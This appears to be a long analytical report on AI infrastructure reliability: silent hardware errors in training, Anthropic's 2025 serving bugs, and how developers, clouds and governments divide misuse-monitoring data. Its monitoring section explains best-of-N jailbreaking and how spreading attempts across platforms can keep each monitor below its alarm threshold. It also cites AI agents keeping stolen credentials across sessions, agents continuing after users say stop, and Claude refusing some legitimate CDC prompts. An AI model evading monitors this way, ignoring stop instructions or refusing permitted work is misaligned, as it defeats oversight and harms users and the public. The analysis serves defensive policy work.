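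### Finding one bad machine among thousands

Meta can combine both kinds of evidence because it owns the machines and the training job. According to Salpekar and colleagues, numerical errors caused 37 of the interruptions (5.5%) to its 32,000-GPU job. Engineers traced these errors to seven servers, so each server stopped the run about five times on average. Finding the cause took several hours to several days.

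In one case, the values of 32 neighbouring parameters out of 2 trillion jumped by more than 10 million. Engineers worked out which server held that part of the model and used diagnostic tools to identify the fault. A cloud customer could work out which server was involved alone, but might need the provider to identify the fault.

Meta then built a deterministic test, designed to give exactly the same result every time on sound hardware. The test trains a model on a single server, using fixed data and repeatable versions of every operation. After a set number of steps, engineers compare the saved checkpoints and treat any server whose checkpoint differs from the others as suspect. This test can find faults that never crash a program.

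Meta's testing may still miss some faulty GPUs because, to make the results repeatable, it switches off the optimisations in FlashAttention, a fast method for computing attention. At ByteDance, 13% of the defective GPUs first showed errors in FlashAttention. Small tests also make training losses harder to compare. Zheng and colleagues found that moving a job to fewer GPUs could change the loss more than a faulty GPU did, because the software divides up the calculations differently.

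ByteDance therefore repeats the affected training run itself. Its system, SDCHunter, reloads the last checkpoint and gives the same data to two copies of the model on different GPUs. It compares short fingerprints of their results to find the group of GPUs where the copies first differ. Engineers remove that group and resume training, then look for the individual faulty GPU offline. ByteDance has used the system in 40 incidents and reports that it cut diagnosis time from days to less than an hour. Making the whole training job deterministic slowed it by less than 0.01%.

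Without a method like this, finding rare faults takes a great deal of computing power. Zheng and colleagues estimate that diagnosing a fault that visibly affects one step in 100 takes 2.9% of the computing power of a full training run, and that diagnosing one that affects one step in 10,000 takes almost as much as three full runs. A developer might therefore reasonably return a whole group of suspect nodes to the provider without knowing which one was bad.

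Replay on a rented cluster also raises a problem of trust. Zheng and colleagues chose not to use a smaller test model because the faults depend so closely on the exact software and data, so the best test of the provider's hardware is the developer's own model, checkpoint and training data. A developer can run the replay itself and pay for the extra GPU time, but if it wants the provider or chip designer to reproduce the fault, it may have to hand over all three.

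### Checking calculations during training

A developer can also look for errors while training continues. One old method adds a checksum to matrix multiplication, the operation that takes up most of training. Suppose the chip multiplies matrices A and B, and let **1** be a column of ones. Then

(AB)**1** = A(B**1**).

The left side adds up each row of the finished product, and the right side computes the same totals with a shorter calculation. If the two disagree, something went wrong.

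Rounding, like a hardware fault, makes checksums disagree. Training often uses 16-bit numbers, which keep only two or three significant digits, so normal rounding can hide a real error. When Ma and colleagues tried checksums with more precise 32-bit numbers, they caught frequent errors on only one of their faulty nodes.

Lei and colleagues got better results at ByteDance by calculating the checksum from the 32-bit totals that the GPU holds before it rounds its answer. Training software already calculates some values twice to save memory, so their system, Aegis, also compares the two results, with little extra computation. When something looks wrong, Aegis checks it again while the GPU would otherwise be idle.

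Aegis found 18 incidents on 13 faulty GPUs in 35 million GPU-hours and slowed training by 0.86%. Only three of the incidents had caused a visible failure, such as an invalid training loss, so a developer that investigated only those failures would have missed the other 15.

The rate is about one incident every eight days for a job on 10,000 GPUs, similar to the one every week or two that Google reported for training Gemini. Thirteen incidents occurred in the first half of the deployment and five in the second, as engineers removed the faulty GPUs. The true rate may be higher, since the count excludes errors that every check missed. ByteDance's other methods found one more faulty GPU, which had corrupted a part of the model that Aegis did not cover.

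Other developers may find this hard to copy. According to *Sketching the Error, Not the Product* (2026), the main matrix multiplications run in closed libraries from the chip vendor, which an outside checking tool cannot modify. The vendor could add such checks to its libraries, and every customer would then have them.

Doing everything twice avoids most of these difficulties but adds more overhead. Park, Kim and colleagues, in *SpareTrain*, reduced this overhead to between 3% and 14% in tests on up to 32 GPUs by using idle time and calculations that training already repeats. If the overhead were the same on 100,000 GPUs, it would equal the work of at least 3,000 of them.

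Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, studied which errors do lasting harm. They trained small models on one GPU and flipped single bits in the numbers going into matrix multiplications. Only flips in the exponent, the part of a number that sets its scale, measurably affected the models' performance. Errors did the most harm in the backward pass, where the software calculates the gradients.

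Training software normally limits extreme gradients by clipping them. If the size of the whole gradient, ‖G‖, exceeds a threshold τ, the software multiplies every gradient by τ/‖G‖. If one corrupted value makes ‖G‖ infinite, this factor becomes zero and wipes out every gradient in the step. In a run on thousands of GPUs, one faulty chip could therefore cancel the work of all the others for that step. Altenbernd and colleagues expect this from the mathematics but tested only one GPU.

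The detector checks for sudden jumps in the size of the weight updates and repeats any suspicious step. It slowed training by about 1%. For the smallest model, the injected faults raised the evaluation loss (the model's error on separate test data) from 3.50 to 3.61, and repeating the suspicious steps brought it back to 3.50. Without the detector, each fault set training back by about 30 to 40 steps.

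The experiment was a favourable test for the detector. The researchers injected faults much more often than they occur in practice, chose the most damaging kinds, and did not inject any while a step was being repeated. Real faults may also differ from the injected ones. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, a 2026 study that simulated faults in the logic gates of a GPU, found that most bit-flip errors affected more than one bit.

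### Research that chip makers and clouds share

Competitors cooperate on this problem. Meta, Google, Intel, Arm, AMD, Microsoft and Nvidia formed a working group at the Open Compute Project, an industry body for data-centre hardware, according to the project's *Computing's Hidden Menace*. The group asked universities for research proposals, and the seven companies helped judge the 19 it received, according to the project's *OCP's Server Resilience Initiative SDC Academic Research Awards Announced*. *Resilient AI*, a set of slides by Rabinovitsj, lists six awards and a specification for server resilience. Semiconductor Engineering's *Ensuring AI Reliability* reports that experts from Nvidia, Google, Meta, Microsoft and other companies also wrote a joint white paper on silent data corruption in AI.

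Some companies also publish their own methods. Meta (2025) described how it looks for silent errors across its AI machines. Google released CPU Check, an open-source test for ordinary processors, and works with processor makers to identify defective parts across the industry. It retests its own machines when a much better test becomes available. In the talk *Silent errors in large scale LLM training*, Nvidia described work on protections for researchers and companies that build GPU clusters.

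These projects make it easier for a provider to adopt a good test. They help developers less if they want to know about the nodes they are renting, because none of the projects appears to include a shared record of which accelerators failed which tests. Companies can publish a test method without revealing how often their own hardware fails the test. Amazon, which supplied the faulty nodes for one of the most useful studies, is not among the seven members that the Open Compute Project names.

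### A compiler bug on Google's chips

Software can also return wrong answers without an error message on healthy chips. In August 2025, Anthropic had this problem with the TPU version of XLA, the compiler that Ma and colleagues had used to make their results repeatable.

To write each word, Claude calculates a probability for every possible next token, sets aside the least likely ones, and picks one of the rest at random. The model is too large for one chip, so the probabilities are spread across many TPUs, and the software has to sort them across all of them.

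In December 2024, Anthropic noticed that its software on TPUs sometimes dropped the most likely token when the temperature, the setting that controls randomness, was zero. Its engineers added a workaround but didn't find the cause until the following August. Claude calculated the probabilities as 16-bit numbers, but the compiler converted some operations to 32 bits because TPUs handle those faster. Two parts of the calculation could then give different results for which token was most likely, and that token sometimes disappeared. The compiler's default settings allowed this conversion, so the compiler was working as designed.

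Anthropic rewrote the code to fix the disagreement and removed the workaround, which no longer seemed necessary. But the workaround had also been hiding a bug in approximate top-k, an operation that finds the most likely tokens quickly by accepting small errors among unlikely ones. For certain model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests the chips process together), the operation returned completely wrong results.

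The bug was hard to reproduce. Whether it appeared could depend on which operations ran before or after it, or on whether an engineer had debugging tools on. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Anthropic confirmed that the bug affected Claude Haiku 3.5 and thought it might have affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3. The company never reproduced it on Sonnet 4, but reversed the change there as a precaution.

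Anthropic's engineers eventually wrote a reproducer, a short program that triggers the bug. It gave correct results on ordinary processors and wrong ones on TPUs. They sent it to the XLA engineers who had developed the algorithm, and the two teams worked on a fix to the compiler. In the meantime, Anthropic switched to an exact version of the operation and accepted a small loss of speed.

A reproducer, which is code that triggers the fault, is unusually easy to share because it need not contain customers' prompts or the model's weights, and the supplier can run it on its own machines. A developer with one defective chip has nothing comparable to send, since the fault may appear only on that chip and with that training run.

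Anthropic does not say in its postmortem whether it had told Google about the missing tokens in December. A customer with a workaround has much less reason to keep looking for the cause, and a supplier has no reason to investigate a fault it hasn't heard about. In this case the bug stayed hidden for another eight months.

### Three bugs at the same time

The compiler bug was one of three that lowered the quality of Claude's answers that summer. Another, a wrong setting on Anthropic's TPU servers, occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. Neither bug affected customers on Bedrock or Vertex AI.

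The third bug did affect Bedrock and Vertex AI. From 5 August, Anthropic's software sent some short requests for Sonnet 4 to servers set up for very long ones, where they got worse answers. At first this affected 0.8% of requests. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests across its servers increased the share, which peaked at 16% of Sonnet 4 requests during one hour on 31 August. The share peaked at 0.18% on Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Vertex AI.

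More people noticed the fault than the 16% figure suggests. About 30% of those who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Later messages in the same conversation usually went to the same server, so some users had a run of bad answers while others had none.

The figures for Bedrock and Vertex AI show that some usage data from the cloud platforms was available for the investigation. Counting misdirected requests doesn't require anyone to read them. Anthropic did not say who supplied the counts. The fix it deployed on 4 September reached all of Vertex AI by 16 September and Bedrock by 18 September.

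Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic did not open an investigation until late that month. At first it could not distinguish the complaints from normal variation in feedback. Its standard tests also missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake and still completes the task. A benchmark that scores only the final answer can therefore miss a fault that users notice. *OpGuard* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues) describes a similar weakness in training, where an overall measure such as the training loss averages out errors in individual operations.

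Privacy rules caused further delay. Anthropic restricts when its engineers may read conversations, especially those that users have not submitted as feedback, so the engineers often could not examine the bad answers they needed to reproduce. The three bugs also overlapped, and their combined symptoms looked like random variation. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's routing change.

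Anthropic has since developed tests that better distinguish working from broken versions of its software, and said it would run quality checks continuously on the systems that serve customers. It also asked users to keep reporting bad answers through a command in Claude Code or the thumbs-down button in its apps. Someone who uses Claude in the product of another company that buys access through Bedrock would normally have neither option.

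## Usage records when a model is sold through a cloud platform

A developer that sells its model through another company's cloud may be unable to read the conversations in which customers misuse the model. Usage counts are enough for billing, but detecting fraud, hacking or weapons research usually requires the text itself, or at least an abuse classifier's score for it. Platforms differ in who holds that text, and in 2026 Anthropic and Amazon changed the terms for the most capable Claude models twice within a few months.

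### Bedrock before June 2026

Bedrock's original design kept developers out of the Amazon accounts that ran their models, so only Amazon could look for misuse there. According to the early June 2026 version of AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, automated classifiers labelled prompts and answers with a type of harm and a confidence level. AWS could use these labels to spot recurring behaviour, but it did not store the text, and its staff did not read it. If the labels suggested a violation, AWS could email the customer to ask for an explanation, and could suspend a customer who didn't answer or comply.

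AWS said only that it "may" share classifier metrics with developers, so Anthropic could expect at most something like a count, for example that 40 requests in one week had scored highly for cyberattacks. Anthropic could not tell from such a count whether the requests came from a criminal or a security firm testing a client's network, or whether the classifier had made a mistake. It also had no example requests to help it improve its own safeguards.

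### How other platforms divide the data

Anthropic has a much more direct role on Microsoft Foundry. Microsoft handles login and billing, so it knows which companies buy Claude and how much they spend. Anthropic runs the model and is the "independent data processor" for prompts and outputs, according to Microsoft documentation quoted in InfoQ's *Claude Reaches GA on Microsoft Foundry*. This also applies to the "Hosted on Azure" option. If automatic safeguards flag a conversation, Anthropic's trust and safety staff may review it, which can take the text outside Microsoft's cloud.

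Google's arrangement is closer to Amazon's. Data that Anthropic requires customers to retain stays in Google's cloud, according to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*. Anthropic's guidance does not identify who reads a flagged conversation there.

Microsoft treats OpenAI's models differently from Claude. It hosts them itself and promises customers that OpenAI has no access to their prompts or outputs. Microsoft monitors for signs of repeated misuse and may then select a sample of the customer's prompts and outputs for review. Another AI model normally reviews the sample first, and authorised Microsoft employees do any further review. They can open only text that the system has flagged or that belongs to a suspicious pattern, and a manager has to approve their access. For models deployed in the European Economic Area, these employees also work there.

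Some customers can get Microsoft's approval to switch off this storage and human review. Automated checks may continue, and if they find signs of severe or recurring abuse, Microsoft can limit the customer's access or ask it to accept human review again. Microsoft does not mention any report to OpenAI in its description of the process.

Terms can also differ within one cloud. Anthropic handles customers' retained data on Claude Platform on AWS, as it does on its own API, but not on Bedrock. Different firms could therefore hold the prompts of two teams at one company, even if both teams use the same model and pay through the same invoice.

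### The developer's case for seeing more

Anthropic argues that some attacks are visible only across many requests. One example is best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one gets past the safeguards. If each variation succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of N succeeds is

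1 − (1 − p)^N.

If each attempt has a 0.5% chance of success, 600 attempts have a 95% chance of at least one success. A system that can search the past month's prompts could find 600 near-copies fairly easily.

Stolen passwords create a similar problem, because a thief's individual requests may look just like an employee's. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026), Anthropic's September 2026 threat report described an operation against about 50 organisations in which an AI agent gave attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions. One of those agents might only have to write a login script, which programmers routinely do for legitimate reasons.

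The developer also knows more about misuse than any one customer or cloud provider, because it sees traffic from many companies and knows which jailbreaks have worked before. It can change the model or its safeguards. Stored text can help innocent customers too, since it lets Anthropic find out why a classifier raised a false alarm.

OpenAI accepts much of this reasoning but has proposed a different solution. Its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) gives the examples of people who coordinate across accounts or disguise threats as routine research, and of an AI agent that continues after its user tells it to stop.

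The case for keeping data for exactly 30 days is weaker. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that Anthropic argues for storage over "a meaningful period of time" without showing why that period should be 30 days. In its announcement, Anthropic also did not report how many attacks it had found only because it had stored the data. An attacker could spread an operation over several months, so a longer period would catch more attacks, but customers would like it even less.

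### The customers' case for keeping the developer out

Many companies chose Bedrock because Amazon acted as a neutral intermediary between them and the model developers. They could try models from several developers under an AWS contract their lawyers had already approved, without sharing their data with any of those developers. Chris Farris, a cloud security researcher, argues in Securosis' *AWS destroyed the value proposition for Bedrock* that Bedrock without this neutrality is just "first-party Anthropic, with fewer features".

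For a regulated company, the problem may be legal. A hospital in the United States needs a business associate agreement with any company that handles its patients' data, and it may have one with AWS but not with Anthropic. In InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic*, one commenter with health data asks whether Anthropic would offer such an agreement through Bedrock. A bank would have to tell its customers about the new company and amend their contracts. Law firms and drug companies also restrict who may see privileged documents or safety reports, and their own staff already have the necessary training and clearance.

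By default, no Anthropic employee can read retained conversations. Only a small group of approved reviewers can open flagged ones, and a log they cannot alter records each access. These measures protect customers from employees who might read their conversations out of curiosity, but they don't help a hospital that has no right to send its data to Anthropic.

European customers also worry about where their data is processed. When Claude became generally available on Foundry, customers could restrict processing to the United States but not to Europe. Some could choose a Swedish deployment, but Microsoft's terms still allowed processing anywhere. A consultant wrote on Reddit that a large Dutch bank had banned Anthropic's models on Foundry for this reason. Microsoft did offer European processing for OpenAI's models.

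Farris also raised the CLOUD Act, an American law under which the authorities can demand data that US companies hold abroad. This objection is weaker than the others because AWS, like Anthropic, is an American company. Sharing data with Anthropic gives a copy to a second company that could receive such a demand, but a customer who wanted to avoid American jurisdiction altogether already had reason not to use Bedrock.

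Storing prompts creates a risk, whoever stores them, because they can be stolen, leaked or subpoenaed until they are deleted. A month of a bank's prompts would be valuable to a thief. Anthropic's case for storage therefore depends on the stored data preventing more harm than it exposes customers to, and neither side has published figures that would show whether it does.

### The launch of Claude Fable 5

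On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. They share an underlying model, but Fable 5 has additional safeguards, particularly against misuse in hacking and biology, and only approved partners can use Mythos 5. Anthropic classed both as Covered Models. Anthropic's *Covered Models* describes such models as much more capable than earlier ones and as creating elevated risk if people misuse them. Anthropic required that prompts and outputs for every Covered Model be kept for 30 days on every platform.

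The rule affected only organisations with zero data retention, because Anthropic already kept the data of consumers and other businesses. Anthropic could keep text for up to two years if its classifiers flagged it, according to PYMNTS's *Microsoft Balks at Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 Data Retention Policy*.

On Bedrock, customers could use the new models only if they chose the "provider_data_share" setting, which allowed Amazon to send their prompts and outputs to Anthropic for retention and human review. AWS warned in its launch post that the data would leave its "data and security boundary". Under the June version of AWS's *Data retention*, Bedrock blocked requests to these models from any account with a stricter setting.

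Security teams had no advance notice of this, according to InfoQ. The new setting became available at the same time as the models, and changes to it appeared in a different part of Amazon's activity logs from ordinary Bedrock events. A company whose alarms covered only the ordinary events would have missed an employee switching on data sharing. AWS provided a way to block the setting across a whole organisation but gave it little publicity.

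Microsoft was among the companies that hesitated to use Fable 5. On 10 June, PYMNTS relayed reports that Microsoft was limiting employees' use of the model while its lawyers studied the retention rules. Microsoft was making this decision as a customer, about its own confidential data.

The dispute over Bedrock had little time to develop because on 12 June Anthropic asked AWS to withdraw both models from all users, citing a US government export control directive. AWS later announced in *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers* that Fable 5 would return to Bedrock with stronger guardrails.

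By the autumn, Amazon had stopped asking customers to share their text with Anthropic. The late November version of AWS's *Data retention* describes a new setting, "aws_review", under which Amazon keeps prompts and outputs for up to 30 days and its own staff can review them. The old setting still exists, so customers who chose it in June don't have to change anything, but it no longer sends data to Anthropic. The new setting doesn't affect older models, so a company can allow review for Fable 5 and still use Claude Opus 4.8 with nothing retained.

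Amazon's documentation is inconsistent about which customer conversations its staff may read. The autumn version of AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* allows human review of traffic flagged by classifiers, while the page on data retention allows review of any request to a model that requires it.

This change met the main objection to sharing data with the developer, but it removed much of what Anthropic had wanted. Amazon's staff can now study a month of suspicious activity on Bedrock, but they cannot compare it with what happened on Anthropic's own API. Neither AWS page describes whether or how they tell Anthropic about confirmed misuse of its model.

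### Storage in the customer's own cloud

Anthropic announced another design, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), on 1 September, alongside Claude Fable 5.1. The customer stores the conversations in its own cloud account and holds the encryption keys. Anthropic says in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* that it worked on the design with more than 100 customers, including every US bank that regulators consider important to the global financial system. AWS (2026) describes the system as a joint project with Anthropic.

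After Claude answers a request, the system moves the prompt and answer to the customer's storage and deletes the temporary copies. For Covered Models, the customer must keep the prompt and answer for 30 days. Software periodically scans the stored text for attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, signs of stolen credentials, and AI agents that exceed their users' instructions. Anthropic's head of safeguards for its most advanced models told Metz that each scan takes 15 minutes.

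When the software finds something suspicious, it creates a short record called a Safety Case. According to Abdullahi in *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta*, the record contains the type of harm, the status of the case and the ID numbers of the relevant conversations, but none of their text. The customer's security team can use the ID numbers to find the conversations, decide what happened and report back to Anthropic. Anthropic also receives an alert but can't open the conversations.

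On Bedrock and the Google-managed version of Claude, the cloud provider runs the monitoring and all the data stays in its environment. It is less clear how much detail about an alert reaches Anthropic from these platforms than from Anthropic's own.

EFS suits customers who objected more to who did the review than to the review itself. It also makes them responsible for the work, so they need staff who can tell a real attack from a false alarm, which small companies may not have. It also assumes that the security team is honest and independent. If the culprit were a senior manager, the alert would go to the manager's colleagues. Anthropic would know the type of harm and could ask the customer questions or restrict access, but it could not check the customer's answers against the text.

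The public beta opened to eligible customers on 23 November, after private tests at companies such as Bridgewater, Salesforce and Stripe. It covers Anthropic's own platform, both routes through AWS, and Google Cloud, with Microsoft Foundry due to follow. In September, Anthropic was aiming to make EFS broadly available that autumn. The rollout began roughly on time but was still limited in late November.

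In the meantime, eligible customers can use Fable models for their own internal applications with zero data retention. Anthropic can change or withdraw this temporary arrangement early, for example in response to misuse. On Bedrock, it ends on 31 December 2026, after which Amazon will keep all these customers' Fable traffic for up to 30 days for automated checks. Amazon plans to let EFS customers use their own storage and encryption keys. A customer that does not want Amazon to hold its text has just over five weeks from the start of the beta to set up EFS, or it can return to an older Claude model that allows zero retention.

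Until these customers move to EFS, nobody can search their past requests for slower attacks. The customers include large banks and other companies whose passwords are especially valuable to thieves. Anthropic accepted this gap to keep them as customers.

### What OpenAI does

OpenAI announced its alternative, Private Safety Processing, on 19 August, when Anthropic still required retention. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) explained at the time that the conversations can stay on infrastructure the customer controls. Automated systems look for patterns across them and send OpenAI only a limited signal, which OpenAI says consists of the alert's category and severity. The customer gets the full alert and can send OpenAI the relevant text to appeal against a restriction or support an investigation.

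OpenAI's system therefore differs less from EFS than the companies' earlier public positions suggested. Both now let customers hold the text while software searches it, and give the developer an alert without the content. OpenAI planned to begin rolling out its system in September. By late November, OpenAI's *Your data* listed it as an available form of zero data retention that requires customers to set up their own storage.

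OpenAI normally keeps API customers' abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days, and customers need approval to have their text left out. Its promise of zero retention has exceptions even for approved customers. OpenAI can tell a customer in writing that a particular model is no longer eligible, and may then store the text in encrypted form on its own infrastructure, with no human review unless the law requires it. It can instead keep the conversations that its classifiers flag and let its staff read them, if it considers this necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks.

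Amazon also offers OpenAI's models on Bedrock, under a less strict rule than it applies to Fable. For all of them except a few open models, Amazon keeps only traffic that a classifier has flagged, for up to 30 days, and does not share it with OpenAI. This gives customers more privacy, but it would miss the attack that Anthropic worries about most, in which each request looks harmless on its own.

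### One attack on several platforms

The table compares these designs. Its last column considers an attacker who uses several platforms at once.

| Design | Who stores the text | Who reviews it | What the developer learns | A pattern spread over several platforms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bedrock before June 2026 | Nobody | Software only | At most, classifier metrics | AWS sees scores for its own part; the developer may see a rise in a total |
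| Fable 5 on Bedrock at launch | Amazon and Anthropic | Anthropic | Full text | Anthropic could compare it with other traffic it holds |
| Fable models on Bedrock, late 2026, standard terms | Amazon | Amazon | No text; other reports unspecified | Amazon sees only the Bedrock part |
| Claude through Anthropic's API or Claude Platform on AWS, standard terms | Anthropic | Anthropic | Full text, if its systems flag it | Anthropic can compare these two routes, but not Bedrock |
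| Claude on Foundry | Anthropic processes the text; the customer's Azure subscription sets retention | Anthropic, for flagged text | Text that its safeguards flag | Microsoft sees accounts and bills; Anthropic sees the flagged text |
| Fable models on Google Cloud, standard terms | Text stays in Google's cloud | Human reviewer unspecified | Unspecified | Google's records cover only its own part |
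| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | Customer | Software, then the customer's staff | An alert without the text | Each customer sees its own part; Anthropic may see separate alerts |
| OpenAI models on Azure | Microsoft, for text selected for human review | Software, then Microsoft staff | No text; other reports unspecified | Microsoft sees only the Azure part |
| OpenAI's API with Private Safety Processing | Customer, or OpenAI with the customer's keys | Software; the customer can investigate | Category and severity of an alert | OpenAI sees separate alerts and would need customers to share text |

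Suppose the attacker with 600 variations of a forbidden prompt sends 200 through Anthropic's API, 200 through Bedrock, and 200 through a stolen account at a bank that uses EFS. The chance of success is still 95%. If each monitoring system raised an alarm at 300 similar prompts, none of them would raise one, whereas a single system that received all 600 would raise it halfway through.

Even if all three systems raised an alarm, somebody would have to connect the alarms. Anthropic would have the text of its own 200 prompts and a Safety Case from the bank with the same category of harm, but it might receive nothing from Bedrock. To establish that one person triggered all three alarms, Anthropic would need text from Amazon and the bank, and both might have good legal reasons to refuse.

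The companies could compare digital fingerprints of prompts instead of the prompts themselves. But ordinary fingerprints match only exact copies, and best-of-N jailbreaking changes the wording each time. A fingerprint that also matches similar texts would work better, but would reveal more about what the customer wrote. Account details might be easier to share. An attacker may use the same payment card or IP address on two platforms, and the companies could match those without reading any prompts.

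The firms also need to tell each other what they have done about an attacker. If Anthropic closes an account on its own API, the same person could try to open one on Bedrock, and Amazon might not know about the ban unless Anthropic told it. A customer suspended by Amazon could likewise try to open an account with Anthropic, which might not know about the suspension.

### Microsoft's warning to OpenAI

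Cloud companies can warn developers without a formal system for sharing usage records. In January 2025, Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed sources, that Microsoft's security researchers had noticed people extracting large amounts of data through OpenAI's API the previous autumn, and that Microsoft had notified OpenAI. The researchers believed these people might be linked to DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, but the report did not establish that DeepSeek was responsible. People may collect a model's answers in bulk to train another model to imitate them, which is called distillation.

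The people involved had reportedly used OpenAI's own API, so OpenAI would normally have had records of their requests. The warning may have helped mainly by letting OpenAI know where to look. Bulk extraction is one of the easier kinds of misuse for a cloud company to notice, because it can show up in the volume and timing of traffic even when each question is ordinary. Someone who needs only one successful answer about a cyberattack would leave much less evidence in the traffic.

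Microsoft had a strong reason to pass on what it saw. It had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI and sold OpenAI's models to its own customers, so a low-priced imitation would have threatened its business too. A cloud company with no stake in the developer would gain less from giving such a warning, and one that trained a competing model might benefit from staying silent.

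## Usage records when a contractor or a government runs the model

When a model runs on a classified government network, its developer learns even less about its use than Anthropic did from Bedrock before June 2026. Amazon might at least have shared a classifier's totals, whereas people who know what a model is doing on a classified network may break the law if they tell the developer.

### How a model reaches a classified network

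The developer usually supplies a finished model to a contractor or cloud company that already has permission to run software on a government agency's network. The contractor connects the model to its own applications and the agency's data. The agency's staff use the model through those applications, and their prompts, the answers and the logs stay inside the network.

Claude reached the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. Anthropic dates its work for the military on classified networks to June 2024. Since March 2025, the Department has used Claude Gov, a version for national security customers, on those platforms, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). One partner is Palantir, a data company whose software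 the military uses widely.

Anthropic can influence Claude Gov mainly before installation. It trains the model to handle classified documents that the commercial version might refuse. According to Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), the government then tests every model in several stages before approving it, and after deployment Anthropic has no access to the model or to any system that monitors it. In a court declaration for Anthropic, reported by WIRED, Ramasamy wrote that the company could provide updates only if the government and its cloud provider approved. AI News' *Anthropic denies it could sabotage AI tools during war* (2026) identifies the provider as AWS.

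Claude Gov produces one kind of usage record, a risk score that a limited monitoring tool gives to prompts. The tool cannot block requests, and Anthropic cannot see the scores, so someone on the government's side would have to notice a suspicious score and decide to report it. Anthropic therefore has only a contractual promise that its ban on certain uses will be followed.

Anthropic still knows what the contract forbids, how it trained the model and how the model behaved in its own tests. It depends on other people to tell it the rest. In 2025, for example, Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, which was using the commercial model. Anthropic heard about the refusals and worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem. It would probably take longer to hear about a refusal on a classified network, because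 the user would first have to find someone allowed to hear about it. Anthropic holds Top Secret clearances, but these do not entitle its employees to the records of a military operation.

In February 2026, Anthropic told Fox News that it works closely with its partners "to ensure compliance" with its usage policies (*AI tool Claude helped capture Venezuelan dictator Maduro in US military raid*). Without seeing prompts or risk scores, Anthropic could ensure compliance mainly by agreeing terms with its partners and asking them questions.

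### The question to Palantir

US forces captured Venezuelan President Nicolás Maduro on 3 January 2026. On 13 February the Wall Street Journal reported that they had used Claude in the operation, through Palantir. Reuters relayed the claim in *US used Anthropic’s Claude during the Venezuela raid, WSJ reports* (2026) but could not immediately verify it. Axios cited two sources of its own in *Pentagon's use of Claude during Maduro raid sparks Anthropic feud* (2026). Anthropic would not comment on whether the military had used Claude in any particular operation.

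Accounts of what Anthropic then asked Palantir differ. A senior official quoted in Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) said an Anthropic executive asked a Palantir executive whether the raid had involved Claude. In the Journal's version, relayed in Daily Sabah's *US reportedly used Anthropic's AI model Claude in Maduro capture*, an Anthropic employee asked a counterpart how the military had used Claude. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *The Cost of Conscience* (2026), citing Axios, makes the stronger claim that Anthropic raised concerns about the use. To check whether a customer is keeping to the contract, a company without logs has to ask whether and how the customer used its model, which is different from objecting to the raid itself.

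The parties also disagree about what the question meant. An administration official told Axios that it had caused "real concerns" in the Department because it implied that Anthropic might not approve. Scientific American reports that Anthropic denies meaning to signal disapproval of any specific operation. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, said on 26 February that the company had never objected to particular military operations. Palantir did not immediately answer Reuters' questions. Most public evidence of the conversation comes from unnamed people, so its exact wording is uncertain.

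An official cited Anthropic's question as a reason to reconsider the partnership, whatever Anthropic meant by it, so another developer in the same position might well decide not to ask.

### The "supply chain risk" designation

The two sides were already arguing over terms before the raid. In autumn 2025, during talks about putting Claude on the Department's GenAI.mil platform, the Department asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. It considered Claude too unreliable for autonomous weapons, and argued that lawmakers had not foreseen what AI could do with data about Americans when they wrote existing surveillance law.

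The Department had previously accepted both bans. They were in force when it cleared Anthropic for Top Secret work and when it signed an agreement worth up to $200 million with the company in July 2025.

On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it didn't, he would declare the company a supply chain risk or obtain Claude without the restrictions under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel firms to supply essential goods. Anthropic refused and called the threats contradictory, since the first implied that the company endangered national security and the second that Claude was essential to national security. On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and on 4 March the company received formal notice that it had been designated a supply chain risk.

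The Department could not replace Claude immediately. Claude was then the only AI system in the Pentagon's classified cloud, according to a Bloomberg report cited in The Decoder's *Anthropic officially deemed supply chain risk, CEO Amodei announces legal challenge*. Hegseth told Anthropic to keep supplying it for up to six months.

Hegseth had announced that military contractors could do no business with Anthropic. But according to *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), the formal letter covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of contracts with the Department. Contractors had 180 days to comply, so they had to work out where their military work relied on Claude.

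Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, set out the government's reasons in a four-page memorandum. He claimed that Anthropic wanted an "operational veto" and might disable or secretly alter Claude during a war. Anthropic replied that it could neither see nor change a deployed model. Its legal defence thus relied partly on its lack of usage records, which had also made its policy harder to enforce.

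The Department had invoked two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin struck down one designation on 27 August. She found it undisputed that Anthropic had no back door into deployed models. The government had also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic, partly because of the company's statements to the press. Lin ruled that the Department had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism.

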